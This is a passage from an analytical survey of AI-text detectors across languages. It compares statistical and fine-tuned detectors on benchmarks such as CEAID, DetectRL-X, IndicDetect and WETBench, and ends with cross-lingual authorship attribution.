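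In both B and C, the machine text still scores lower than the human text, so only the cut-off is wrong. With a cut-off of 1.2, Binoculars would classify the texts in B correctly, but finding that cut-off requires labelled texts in B, and statistical detectors are meant to work without them.

The language B failure has occurred in real tests. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian and Urdu texts, using Falcon models for scoring. The detector rarely flagged human writing but missed much of the machine text in all four languages. They suggest that a stronger multilingual pair of models would help. In the tests for *Luminol-AIDetect*, a more recent detector, Binoculars labelled every text as human-written in seven languages, including Czech, Hungarian, Slovak and Slovenian.

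A detector may miss machine-written text even in a language its scoring model was trained on. According to La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, Falcon's training data was mostly English, German, Spanish and French. Binoculars, which scores text with Falcon, still missed 76% of the German machine-written texts in the *Luminol-AIDetect* tests, against 0.3% of the English ones.

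Perplexity also varies between languages within a single multilingual model. In *mGPT*, Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 61 languages. The larger version's perplexity on ordinary text was between 2 and 10 in most of them but up to 20 in others, so a single perplexity cut-off can't suit them all. When they compared tokenisers, they divided the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens, because different tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by characters would also reduce the error in language C. Bao and colleagues accept that no single scoring model can cover every language and every kind of text.

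### Ten detectors in seven languages

Macko and Kopal's benchmark, CEAID, covers Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. Its news articles come from MULTITuDE and its social media posts from MultiSocial. Eight language models wrote the machine texts. Six of them appear in both domains, Llama 2 only in the news articles and Gemini only in the posts.

The design removes much of the imbalance that makes other multilingual scores hard to compare. Each language has the same number of human and machine texts in each domain, with 1,000 test texts in all. Every fine-tuned detector was trained on 3,944 texts, either all in one language or divided equally among five.

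The detectors were of three types:

- The statistical detectors were Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and LLM-Deviation. All three used mGPT, the model by Shliazhko and colleagues, to do the scoring.
- The ready-made detectors had already been trained by other researchers, one of them for Chinese. Macko and Kopal ran them without further training.
- The fine-tuned detectors started from mDeBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2, which Macko and Kopal trained on CEAID texts.

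The table shows the AUC over all seven languages and the share of machine texts caught at a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

| Detector | Type | AUC | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Fine-tuned | 0.976 | 90% |
| mDeBERTa | Fine-tuned | 0.974 | 87% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Fine-tuned | 0.966 | 87% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 0.962 | 82% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 0.790 | 41% |
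| Binoculars | Statistical | 0.768 | 39% |
| LLM-Deviation | Statistical | 0.689 | 18% |
| BLOOMZ-3B detector | Ready-made | 0.674 | 15% |
| Chinese RoBERTa detector | Ready-made | 0.649 | 15% |
| Longformer detector | Ready-made | 0.563 | 7% |

Each figure for a fine-tuned detector comes from the version whose training languages worked best on that measure, which slightly overstates performance. The gap to Fast-DetectGPT is much too large for this to matter, since even the weakest of the four fine-tuned detectors caught twice as many machine texts. The ready-made detectors were close to useless, and the Longformer detector caught 7% of machine texts when random flagging would have caught 5%.

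The comparison also favours the fine-tuned detectors because the same eight models wrote both their training and test texts. Statistical detectors don't have this advantage, so the gap would probably be smaller on text from an unfamiliar model. The eight models are well behind the ones people use now.

The statistical detectors' performance varied widely by generator. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.967 on Llama 2 but only 0.631 on Mistral and 0.638 on OPT-IML. The best fine-tuned detector scored between 0.963 and 0.990 on all eight generators. Macko and Kopal suggest that Mistral and OPT-IML may have written poor text in these languages, or that mGPT may resemble some generators more than others. In either case, a statistical detector's average score depends heavily on which generators a benchmark includes.

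Deliberate disguise of machine text hurt the statistical detectors much more than the best fine-tuned ones.

### Does the scoring model have to know the language?

The scoring model's knowledge of a language did not decide how well Fast-DetectGPT performed. Its highest AUCs were on Croatian (0.823) and Slovenian (0.813), which mGPT's list of training languages does not include. Its lowest was on Hungarian (0.759), which is one of the three CEAID languages on that list, along with German and Polish.

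One explanation is that mGPT learned enough from related languages such as Polish. Another is that the generators wrote worse Croatian and Slovenian, which would have made their texts easier to spot. AUC also does not reflect shifts in the overall level of the scores between languages.

In CEAID, LLM-Deviation's AUC on news averaged 0.807 across the seven languages taken separately, but fell to 0.706 when Macko and Kopal pooled the texts from all the languages. Pooling lowers AUC when human texts in one language get scores typical of machine texts in another, as with the human texts in C and the machine texts in English in the invented table. The loss was much smaller for Binoculars (0.847 to 0.834) and Fast-DetectGPT (0.857 to 0.849), probably because both compare a text with what a model would predict in that language.

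This is good evidence for using a ratio or a standardised score instead of raw predictability. When the scoring model is multilingual, the correction removes most of the shift between these seven languages, which all use the Latin alphabet. The detectors are still not accurate, since even within a single language Fast-DetectGPT's news scores ranged from 0.787 to 0.909.

### News and social media

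The human news articles average 115 words and the human social media posts only nine, so a detector has far less text to analyze in each post. Most detectors did worse on the posts, but two did much better.

| Detector | AUC on news | AUC on social media |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.951 |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.849 | 0.762 |
| Binoculars | 0.834 | 0.770 |
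| LLM-Deviation | 0.706 | 0.805 |
| BLOOMZ-3B detector | 0.563 | 0.763 |
| Chinese RoBERTa detector | 0.622 | 0.674 |
| Longformer detector | 0.650 | 0.476 |

Macko and Kopal attribute the differences among the ready-made detectors to the kinds of text they were originally trained on. That can't explain LLM-Deviation's results, because it isn't trained. Much of its apparent weakness on news comes from pooling the languages, although it also did poorly on Hungarian news alone (0.643, against 0.899 on Hungarian posts).

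An AUC of 0.95 on nine-word posts is surprisingly high. Length may partly explain it, because Gemini's posts average 66 words and most of the other models also write longer posts than the humans do. A detector could do fairly well on Gemini's posts just by counting words. Length can't be the only cue, though, because OPT-IML's texts are shorter than the human ones in both domains and the fine-tuned Llama still had an AUC of 0.963 on them. Testing on human and machine posts of matched length would show how much length matters.

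Slovenian posts were also unusually hard for the fine-tuned detectors. The best version of each scored at least 0.989 on Slovenian news, but between 0.848 and 0.931 on Slovenian posts.

### Which languages to train on

The training languages were Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian and Polish, which give 31 combinations, from one language to all five. Macko and Kopal trained each of the four base models on every combination and tested the resulting 124 detectors on all seven languages. The AUCs below are averages over the four base models.

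| Training languages | All seven languages | Slovak | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| German, Hungarian, Polish | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.953 |
| German, Polish | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.951 |
| Polish | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| Czech | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.941 |
| German | 0.946 | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| Hungarian | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Croatian | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.859 |

All five versions trained on a single language finished in the bottom ten of the 31. German was in nine of the top ten combinations and Polish in eight. Macko and Kopal therefore recommend training on at least two languages, ideally from different families.

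The ranking is uncertain, partly because only about a third of the differences between combinations were statistically significant, including the one between the best and the worst. Combinations also have an advantage in the first column of scores, because a detector trained on five languages is tested on only two unfamiliar ones, while a detector trained on one language is tested on six.

Slovak and Slovenian are a fairer test because no detector was trained on either. The best combination of training languages beat the best single language by 0.013 on Slovak and 0.008 on Slovenian. On Slovenian, a detector trained only on Polish scored slightly higher (0.945) than one trained on all five languages (0.941). Training on several languages therefore seems to help only a little when the test language is new to every detector.

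Detectors trained on Croatian and tested on Slovenian performed worst in the experiment. Macko and Kopal call the result surprising. Both are South Slavic languages and the two countries share a border, so Croatian seems the natural choice for anyone without Slovenian training data. The four base models' scores varied a lot (the standard deviation was 0.058), so one or two of them may have pulled the average down.

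Still, the rest of the experiment suggests that the Croatian texts did do harm. Adding Croatian to the 15 combinations without it lowered the score on Slovenian in 13 cases, left it unchanged in one and raised it by 0.002 in another.

La Cava and colleagues found the same weakness in a different task, using news from the same source. Their classifiers had to decide whether a person or one of seven language models had written a text, and random guessing would give a macro-F1 of 0.125. One classifier, mdok, scored 0.32 on Slovenian after training on Croatian, but 0.76 on Croatian after training on Slovenian. The other two classifiers they tested this way also did worse on Slovenian than on Croatian (0.53 against 0.80, and 0.15 against 0.67).

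Two languages are equally close in both directions, so closeness can't explain this. A better guess is that the Croatian texts have some quirk, such as formatting on Croatian news sites, that the models learned to treat as a sign of human writing. Human-written Slovenian texts would then look less human to the models because they lack it. But this might not account for the social media posts, and neither study checked for such a quirk.

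The choice of training languages affected the share of machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate far more than it affected AUC. Across the 31 combinations, the average AUC ranged from 0.933 to 0.967, while the average share caught ranged from 17% to 85%. Training on Czech and Croatian together gave the lowest share, despite an AUC of 0.948. The average share of 0.168 and standard deviation of 0.335 are possible only if three of the four detectors caught almost nothing and the fourth caught about 67%.

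These three detectors probably gave their highest possible score to more than 5% of the human texts. No cut-off could then separate those texts from machine texts with the same score, so the only way to keep the false positive rate under 5% was to flag nothing. Detectors trained on Czech, German and Croatian had the same problem with Slovenian. Their AUC was 0.923, but they caught only 0.2% of machine texts, which made them unusable on Slovenian at that false positive rate.

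### Shuffling the text

*Luminol-AIDetect* aims to make statistical detection work in languages other than English. The detector measures a text's perplexity before and after shuffling the text. The idea is that each part of a language model's prose follows closely from the last, so shuffling should disrupt it more than it disrupts human writing.

The detector works in four steps:

1. It shuffles the order of the sentences within each paragraph. If a paragraph has only one sentence, it shuffles the words instead.
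2. It computes the perplexity of the original and the shuffled text with GPT-Neo, a small open model.
3. It combines the two figures in several ways, such as their sum, difference and ratio.
4. It compares each result with two probability curves, one fitted to human texts and one to machine texts, and the majority decides. It can also decline to judge a text that fits neither curve.

The researchers fitted the curves once, on English news and articles generated by GPT-3, and tested the detector on news in 18 of the 21 languages in MULTITuDE's third version. The average false positive rate was close to 0 and the average miss rate was 0.087. The table gives the share of machine texts that each detector missed in English and in the CEAID languages.

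| Language | *Luminol-AIDetect* | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| German | 2.7% | 46.0% | 75.7% |
| Polish | 5.7% | 69.3% | 98.0% |
| Czech | 11.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Croatian | 17.0% | 63.0% | 99.7% |
| Hungarian | 21.3% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Slovak | 22.0% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Slovenian | 51.3% | 81.3% | 100% |

The new detector is much better than the two older ones, but it is weakest in the Central European languages. It missed an average of 19% of machine texts in these seven languages, including more than half of the Slovenian ones, compared with 2% in the other eleven languages.

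Binoculars did far worse in this test than in CEAID, where its AUC on Czech news was 0.877. But this test counted errors at a cut-off and used Falcon for scoring instead of the multilingual mGPT.

The figures for *Luminol-AIDetect* itself need several qualifications. All the machine texts in the multilingual test were news articles by GPT-3.5, an old model. The researchers chose one group of settings to minimise false positives and another to minimise misses, apparently by comparing results on the test languages themselves. So the two headline figures seem to come from different versions of the detector, and a user can run only one at a time. The version for low false positives declines to judge texts that fit neither curve, which may have kept some human texts from counting as errors. With about 300 human articles per language, a false positive rate of 0 could also be partly luck.

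The scoring model still matters. With GPT-2 in place of GPT-Neo, the average false positive rate over the 18 languages rose to 6.1%. According to the paper, very short texts, such as CEAID's nine-word posts, remain an open problem.

More fundamentally, the detector may not measure coherence at all. In the English news articles used to fit the curves, the machine texts had about ten paragraphs each, with an average of 1.1 sentences per paragraph, while the human texts had a single paragraph of about 19 sentences. The detector therefore shuffled words in most of the machine text and whole sentences in the human text. Shuffling words produces gibberish, which will raise perplexity sharply no matter who wrote the text.

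The results for English fit this suspicion. In news, shuffling multiplied the perplexity of machine texts by 15 on average and that of human texts by 1.3. In scientific abstracts, where machine texts have longer paragraphs, it multiplied them by 1.5 and 1.3. Much of the signal in news may therefore come from line breaks, as with the arXiv abstracts that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined.

Since the curves for all 18 languages came from this English news, the Slovenian misses may partly reflect how GPT-3.5 laid out its Slovenian articles. A human journalist who writes one-sentence paragraphs, as many news sites prefer, might also be falsely accused of using AI. Removing line breaks from the human and machine texts before running the detector would show how much its accuracy depends on layout.

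## Stress tests in eight widely used languages and three Indian ones

Macko and Kopal's results come from seven languages of one region, all written in the Latin alphabet. DetectRL-X, by Wu and colleagues, covers eight major languages in four scripts. *IndicDetect* covers Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and WETBench covers Wikipedia editing in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Fine-tuned detectors beat statistical ones on all three benchmarks. Each uses the same kinds of text and the same generators for every language it covers, which makes it better evidence than most on whether some languages are harder for detectors. All F1 and AUC scores in this section are out of 100.

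### What DetectRL-X contains

The eight languages are English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. For each one, Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 human texts from before 2022 in each of six categories: academic papers, news, fiction, Wikipedia entries, general web pages, and marketing pages written to rank well in search engines. One of four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-Max) then briefly summarised each text and wrote a new one from the summary. The human and machine texts therefore cover the same subjects, and their average lengths are close (567 and 534 words).

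This gave 144,000 human texts and 144,000 machine texts. The team made the other 3.17 million texts in the dataset by refining these with AI, altering them to confuse detectors, or cutting them to fixed lengths. The human writing in the dataset is therefore much less varied than the dataset's size suggests.

The team also removed human texts with very high perplexity and a few with very low perplexity. Statistical detectors are most likely to wrongly flag human texts with low perplexity, so removing some of these texts may make the detectors' false positive rates look slightly lower than they are.

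### The two scores

Wu and colleagues tested twelve detectors and reported two scores for each. Both are macro-F1, but they use different cut-offs:

- For the best F1, the cut-off is the one with the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate on the training texts.
- For the F1 at 1% false positives, the cut-off is the one that flags 1% of the human training texts.

The second score is easy to misread because its scale starts well above zero. Half of the test texts are human. A detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 66.7 on human texts and 0 on machine texts, so its macro-F1 is 33.3. If the detector flags exactly 1% of human texts and catches a share *t* of machine texts, the score is:

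macro-F1 = ½ × [2t ÷ (t + 1.01) + 1.98 ÷ (2.99 − t)]

The formula gives 99.5 with *t* = 1, the highest score possible with 1% false positives, and 59.7 with *t* = 0.30. Binoculars scored 59.75, so it caught only about 30% of machine texts if its false positive rate on the test texts stayed at 1%.

### Results on familiar data and unseen languages

The table gives the two scores for six of the twelve detectors. "Familiar" means the training and test texts had the same mix of languages, kinds of text and generators.

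| Detector | Familiar, best F1 | Familiar, 1% false positives | Unseen languages, best F1 | Unseen languages, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 99.96 | 99.50 | 97.63 | 95.70 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 99.95 | 99.50 | 96.62 | 88.35 |
| BiScope | 92.85 | 83.66 | 79.94 | 62.09 |
| GECScore | 83.22 | 61.74 | 78.40 | 65.59 |
| Binoculars | 75.87 | 59.75 | 73.65 | 60.51 |
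| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.22 | 42.43 | 53.18 | 43.67 |

BiScope trains a classifier on features that a language model extracts from each text. GECScore has a language model correct a text's grammar and measures how much the text changes. Most detectors lost accuracy when the team altered the test texts, and paraphrasing generally lowered it more than typing errors and similar noise did.

The two fine-tuned models are almost perfect on familiar data, and their score of 99.50 at 1% false positives is the highest possible. To test detection in unseen languages, DetectRL-X trained each detector on one language at a time. mDeBERTa's score dropped little, whereas scores in MULTITuDE fell from 93 to 69 when detectors moved from English to other languages. One possible reason is that the four generators in DetectRL-X, unlike the older ones in MULTITuDE, write well in all their languages, so patterns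 in their text carry over from one language to another.

The statistical detectors lost only a few points on unseen languages, because they learn only a cut-off from the training texts. But even that cut-off can work poorly in another language. Wu and colleagues reported an average log-probability per token of −2.48 for human texts and −2.11 for machine texts in English. In Chinese the averages were −2.47 and −2.26, so the gap is little more than half as wide. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best English cut-off flags 71% of machine texts and 34% of human texts in English, compared with 55% and 39% in Chinese.

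A detector with a good average score can also do very badly on one pair of languages. The mDeBERTa model trained on Russian had a best F1 of 93.44 on Spanish, but only 59.12 with the cut-off for 1% false positives. The drop almost certainly came from flagging human-written texts. On Russian, the model's best cut-off already flagged far fewer than 1% of human texts, so the 1% cut-off was looser. A looser cut-off cannot catch fewer machine texts, so the lower score must come from wrongly flagging more human ones. A score of 59.12 implies that the detector flagged roughly two thirds of the human-written Spanish texts. XLM-RoBERTa scored nearly the same on this pair (93.78 and 59.61).

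### Does a language's grammar matter?

Wu and colleagues grouped the languages by complexity, based on how many forms their words take and how far they are from English. Arabic, Russian and Chinese were in the high group, the other European languages in the middle group, and English alone in the low group. On familiar data, the average best F1 of four representative detectors was 81.9 for the high group, 83.5 for the middle group and 80.5 for English. Arabic had the highest average (85.6) and Russian the lowest (80.5), although both are in the high group. mDeBERTa scored above 99 in every language.

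Statistical detectors also did better on some other languages than on English. In DetectRL-X, with a separate cut-off for each language, Binoculars scored lowest on English (66.85) and highest on German (82.49). Binoculars did much worse on German than on English in the *Luminol-AIDetect* tests, but those used older machine texts and Falcon models for scoring, while DetectRL-X used the multilingual Qwen 2.5.

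Missing training data lowered scores much more than any difference between languages did. On the harder three-class task described below, mDeBERTa scored between 92 and 98 on every language it was trained on, but about 20 points lower on languages it was not trained on. This suggests that finding labelled texts in a new language matters more for building a detector than the language's grammar does.

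This conclusion may not hold for languages with little text online. All eight languages here have plenty, and mDeBERTa was pretrained on a great deal of text in each. The complexity groups are also crude. Chinese words barely change form, and the language is in the high group mainly because it is so unlike English. When a detector scores above 99 in every language, there is also almost no room to see differences between languages.

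### Human text refined by AI

Many people write a text themselves and then have a chatbot improve it. Wu and colleagues put such text in a third class, arguing that it is generally acceptable while fully machine-written text is usually restricted. For this class, they had Qwen-Max polish, expand or condense each human text. Machine text that Qwen-Max edited in the same ways stayed in the machine class.

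The boundary of this class is debatable. Under the polishing prompt, the model had to rewrite the whole text in its own style while keeping the length and meaning, which goes far beyond correcting grammar. Ammar and colleagues produced the AI half of their Urdu dataset in much the same way and labelled it AI-generated. The same text could therefore have different labels in the Urdu dataset and DetectRL-X.

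| Detector | Two classes, familiar | Three classes, familiar | Three classes, unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 99.96 | 96.81 | 76.26 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 99.95 | 94.40 | 69.12 |
| BiScope | 92.85 | 70.10 | 53.46 |
| GECScore | 83.22 | 56.60 | 53.29 |
| Binoculars | 75.87 | 44.06 | 46.05 |

Random guessing among three classes would score about 33. Statistical detectors do badly because a predictability score can't separate refined human text from machine text. The team gave these detectors two cut-offs, expecting refined human text to score between machine text and untouched human text. But the average log-probability was −1.83 for machine text, −1.83 for human text polished by Qwen-Max, −1.83 for condensed human text, −1.86 for expanded human text, and −2.24 for untouched human text.

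mDeBERTa's 96.81 shows that other cues exist, but some of them may be peculiar to the dataset. Qwen-Max did all the refining, while it wrote only a quarter of the machine texts, so a detector might learn to recognise Qwen-Max's editing habits. Refined texts are also shorter, at 475 words on average. A test on human texts refined by a different model would show how much of the score depends on Qwen-Max.

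The three-class detectors also perform poorly on unfamiliar text. mDeBERTa fell to 79.17 on unseen kinds of text and 76.26 on unseen languages. The second figure includes each detector's score on the language it was trained on. Without those scores, the average is 73.6. The table gives mDeBERTa's averages by training language.

| Training language | Average over the seven other languages | Lowest score |
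|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 83.8 | Chinese, 70.1 |
| Spanish | 82.1 | Chinese, 59.9 |
| French | 81.7 | Chinese, 60.8 |
| English | 80.9 | Chinese, 68.6 |
| German | 75.2 | Spanish, 67.4 |
| Russian | 72.3 | Spanish, 62.5 |
| Arabic | 59.7 | Spanish, 54.4 |
| Chinese | 52.7 | Spanish, 40.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that transferring detectors between language families is especially hard. Across their four representative detectors, average F1 fell from 65–75 to 40–55 when detectors trained on an Indo-European language were tested on Arabic or Chinese.

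The mDeBERTa scores only partly fit that conclusion. Detectors trained on other languages did poorly on Chinese, but they did best on Arabic, with an average score of 83.6. A detector trained on Portuguese scored 90.2 on Arabic, while one trained on Arabic scored 62.1 on Portuguese. As with Croatian and Slovenian, the difference between the two directions probably comes from some quirk of the training texts, in this case the Arabic ones.

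Some of the errors could be expected from how predictable the text was. A detector labelled a novel's acknowledgements as machine-written, although a person wrote them to thank the staff of an estate for their support. Acknowledgements follow a formula, and this passage was more predictable than the average machine text. A detector also mistook a machine-written letter dated 1892 for human work, because its old-fashioned vocabulary made it less predictable.

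### Short texts

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of length by cutting texts at sentence boundaries to about 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. Sixty-four tokens is roughly 50 English words. mDeBERTa's score rose from 96 at the shortest length to nearly 100 at the longest on two classes, and from 66 to 97 on three. With three classes, its advantage over random guessing is therefore about half as large at 64 tokens as at 512.

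A statistical detector's scores are more variable and lower for short texts. Scores for human texts vary about twice as much at 64 tokens as at 512 (a standard deviation of 0.83 against 0.42), because the average covers fewer words. Machine texts have an average log-probability of −1.83 at 512 tokens but −2.37 at 64, probably because a model has little context for predicting the opening words. Assuming a bell curve again, a detector that uses the best cut-off for long texts, about −2.0, at every length would catch 68% of long machine texts but only 24% of short ones.

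Short texts were also harder in Arabic, Russian and Chinese than in the other languages. Averaged over the representative detectors, scores at the shortest lengths were 45 to 55 for those three and 55 to 65 for the rest. The gap narrowed as texts got longer.

### Hindi, Telugu and Tamil

DetectRL-X covers no language written in a Brahmic script, the family that includes most of India's writing systems. *IndicDetect*, from the same laboratory in Macau, adds Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. For each language, it has 1,000 human texts in each of four genres: academic writing, news, film reviews and creative writing. GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote a matching 1,000 texts per genre.

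The human texts came from news sites, journals, film sites and poetry collections. The Telugu texts, for example, came from Google News, the review site 123Telugu, the *Auchithyam* journal and a song lyrics website. The team limited only the Tamil texts to those published before 2022, so some Hindi and Telugu news or reviews labelled human may have been written by a chatbot.

The team first generated the machine texts with a fixed prompt for each kind of text, and nearly all the academic texts in Telugu began with almost the same sentence. A detector could have scored very well by memorising that sentence, but would have failed on any Telugu essay with a different opening. The team therefore extracted four keywords from each human text and had the model write a new text around them. The prompts then varied as much as the human texts did, and each machine text had the same subject as the human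 text it was based on.

The creative writing data may have another flaw. The human examples are mostly poems and song lyrics, but the models' prompts led to story-like passages. A detector could separate verse from prose without learning to recognize AI-written text.

Each test used 500 training texts and 500 test texts, all at least 400 tokens long. The table gives the AUC on familiar texts and the average F1 over three harder tests: an unfamiliar kind of text, an unfamiliar generator and altered text.

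| Detector | AUC, Telugu | AUC, Hindi | AUC, Tamil | F1, Telugu | F1, Hindi | F1, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 85.2 | 92.6 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| Log-Rank | 84 | 77 | 78 | 76.3 | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| Binoculars | 86 | 76 | 90 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 77.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 83 | 62 | 84 | 74.0 | 58.1 | 70.3 |
| LRR | 55 | 78 | 47 | 48.6 | 77.8 | 63.4 |

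Log-Rank uses the position of each actual word in a model's ranked list of guesses, and LRR combines those ranks with the words' probabilities. A different statistical detector did best in each language. LRR did best on Hindi but was close to chance on Telugu and Tamil, so a statistical detector's good result in one Indian language is a poor reason to choose it for another.

The paper calls its F1 scores macro-F1, but they must be F1 on machine texts alone, because some of the published values are 0.00. A detector that flagged nothing would still label every human text correctly, so its macro-F1 would be above 0. On familiar Tamil texts, LRR had an F1 of 86 with an AUC of 47, which is possible only if most of the test texts were machine-written. The whole dataset has three machine texts for every human one, before alterations. With that mix, a detector that flagged every text would have an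 F1 of 2 × 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 86. Some of the statistical detectors' F1 scores that look respectable are therefore no better than the score from flagging every text.

Hindi has the lowest average for both XLM-RoBERTa models, and the team calls it the most challenging of the three languages. For the large model, the difference comes entirely from altered text. On unfamiliar kinds of text and unfamiliar generators, the large model scored between 95.7 and 97.6 in all three languages. This supports DetectRL-X's finding that scores differ little between languages once a detector has training data.

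On altered Hindi, the large model still had an AUC of 99, but its F1 was only 61. It ranked the texts almost perfectly, so the low F1 came from a badly placed cut-off. The team chose cut-offs from 20 validation texts per class, too few to place one precisely. With 20 human texts, the smallest measurable false positive rate above zero is 5%. The paper also doesn't report F1 at a fixed false positive rate, so its results don't show how many Hindi, Telugu or Tamil writers a detector would wrongly accuse.

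Predictability scores on this dataset also depend on the scoring model. In a separate analysis, the team measured perplexity with IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages. Machine-written Hindi had lower perplexity than human Hindi (2.8 against 4.1 in the training texts), which is the pattern statistical detectors rely on. But machine-written Telugu had higher perplexity than human Telugu (6.9 against 6.0), and the same was true of Tamil. When the detectors used a Qwen model instead, plain log-probability separated human and machine Telugu fairly well, with an AUC of 85.

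These results cover only clean, single-script prose. The team discarded any text with more than 5% of its tokens in another script, which excludes much everyday writing that mixes in English words.

### Editing tasks on Wikipedia

The machine texts in most benchmarks come from a request for a whole article. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025), in *WETBench*, tested detectors on smaller jobs that Wikipedia editors might give to a chatbot. The human texts are from versions of articles that predate ChatGPT. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did three tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese:

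- They wrote the opening paragraph of a new section, using retrieved web pages and questions about its content.
- They summarised an article to produce its introduction.
- They rewrote a biased sentence in neutral language, changing as little as possible.

The table gives the accuracy of a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa and of Binoculars, averaged over the four generators. Humans wrote half of the texts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

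| Task | XLM-RoBERTa, English | Portuguese | Vietnamese | Binoculars, English | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 91% | 90% | 88% | 61% | 69% | 66% |
| New paragraphs | 83% | 79% | 86% | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Neutral sentences | 61% | 64% | 59% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Across all settings, trained detectors averaged 78% and statistical ones 58%. Results varied far more by task than by language. Quaremba and colleagues chose Vietnamese as their low-resource language, yet Binoculars did better on it than on English in every task. XLM-RoBERTa's 86% average on Vietnamese paragraphs is inflated by one generator, Mistral, which often failed to follow Vietnamese prompts and produced garbled text that was easy to detect (98%). Without Mistral, the average is 82%.

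The neutral sentences are hard to classify because most of their words are still human-written and because they are short. In the English data, human editors deleted only 14% of the words in a biased sentence and added 7%, and the models learned from examples to edit just as lightly. XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy was 61% on the English sentences and 76% on whole English paragraphs rewritten in the same way.

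These accuracies are much lower than the near-perfect scores that the same kind of detector achieved on DetectRL-X. WETBench had far fewer training texts for each test, which may explain some of the gap. But XLM-RoBERTa ranked the *IndicDetect* texts almost perfectly after training on only 500, so the type of task probably matters more.

*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, supports this. It tested twelve detectors on text from six generators in the same three languages, and compared texts from editing tasks with those from generic requests such as "write an article about machine learning". Accuracy on the editing tasks was lower by up to 32% for statistical detectors, 20% for ready-made ones and 10% for those trained on the task.

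Detectors trained on the editing tasks also worked on generic machine text, even in news and reviews, but detectors trained on generic text failed on the editing tasks. Quaremba and colleagues found that the generic detectors had learned superficial quirks of machine output. DetectRL-X's machine texts are closer to generic text, because each model wrote freely from a short summary, so a detector that scores 99.96 on them may do much worse on a paragraph that an editor wrote with a chatbot's help.

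## Attribution across languages: human authors and language models

The benchmarks for European and Indian languages mostly test whether a system can tell machine-written text from human writing. Identifying which person or language model wrote a text requires finer evidence of style, and most languages have few texts by known authors to train on. The attribution studies for Albanian, Urdu and Serbian each used a collection of texts in that language. Other researchers train one system on many languages, which works well on those languages but much less well on others.

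### The languages in PAN's contests

PAN's contests on human authors covered seven languages in the 2010s, all of them European, and then narrowed to English.

| Years | Task | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Verification | English, Greek, Spanish |
| 2014, 2015 | Verification | Dutch, English, Greek, Spanish |
| 2018 | Attribution | English, French, Italian, Polish, Spanish |
| 2019 | Attribution | English, French, Italian, Spanish |
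| 2020 to 2023 | Verification | English |

The contests of 2016 and 2017 used Dutch, English and Greek, but they asked teams to sort unlabelled texts into groups by author.

PAN moved to English in 2020 with a huge fan-fiction collection. Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025) point out in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* that most author-labelled datasets outside English have at most a few hundred authors and a single kind of text.

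### One model for 36 languages

Kim and colleagues tried to overcome the shortage by pooling languages. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on pairs of texts by 4.5 million authors. Of those authors, 92% wrote in English, and their texts were of ten kinds, including Reddit posts, novels and medical papers. The other 35 languages have about 350,000 authors in total, all Wikipedia editors, ranging from 76,019 in French to three in Cherokee.

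The model turns each text into a list of numbers. Training moves the two texts by one author closer together and pushes texts by different authors apart. For a text *a*, the penalty that training tries to reduce is:

penalty = −log [ e^(s(a, a′) ÷ 0.1) ÷ Σ e^(s(a, b) ÷ 0.1) ]

Here a′ is the other text by the same author, s is the similarity of two texts (at most 1), and the sum runs over the texts *b* by other authors in the same training batch.

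Most of this comparison is wasted when a batch mixes languages. Suppose *a* is in Greek, and the batch contains another author's Greek text, with a similarity of 0.5, and a Thai text, with a similarity of 0. The Greek text adds e⁵, or about 148, to the sum, and the Thai text adds 1. The model learns almost nothing from the Thai text, because telling Greek from Thai requires no knowledge of style. The team therefore filled each batch with texts in a single language.

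The other shortcut is to identify authors by topic, since people tend to return to the same subjects. To discourage this, the team treated the most frequent tokens in the training data as function words and hid a random 20% of the remaining tokens during training. The method needs no grammar software or word lists, so it can be applied to Kazakh as easily as to English.

To test the model, the team took one text by each test author and ranked the second texts of all test authors in that language by similarity to it. The score, Recall@8, is the share of cases in which the same author's second text ranked in the top eight.

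Single-language batches raised Recall@8 from 49.8% to 56.0% on languages in the training data and from 32.8% to 39.2% on new ones. Masking raised the score from 22.6% to 24.7%, but only in a test on English, so its benefit in other languages is an assumption. Hiding everything outside a fixed list of function words cut the score to 10.3%. The team attributes this drop to training on fragments but testing on complete texts.

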